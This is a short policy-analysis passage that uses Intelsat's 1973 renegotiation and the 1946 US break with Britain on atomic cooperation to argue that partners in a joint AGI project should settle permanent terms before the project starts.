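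The histories of Intelsat and the atomic bomb suggest that a powerful partner keeps its word while it still needs the other partners. In 1973 the United States accepted new Intelsat terms that capped its votes at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system. It still needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their land. By 1946, the United States no longer needed Britain's help to make atomic bombs, and it broke its promise to Britain.

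An AGI project would at first depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. That dependence would shrink once the project had enough chips, and might disappear if AGI could design replacements. Forethought's plan for a joint project would nevertheless let the partners wait up to five years after AGI to settle its permanent terms. Intelsat's members could safely wait because they expected America's lead to shrink. America's lead in AGI might grow, so its partners would have more bargaining power before the project started than when they settled the permanent terms.
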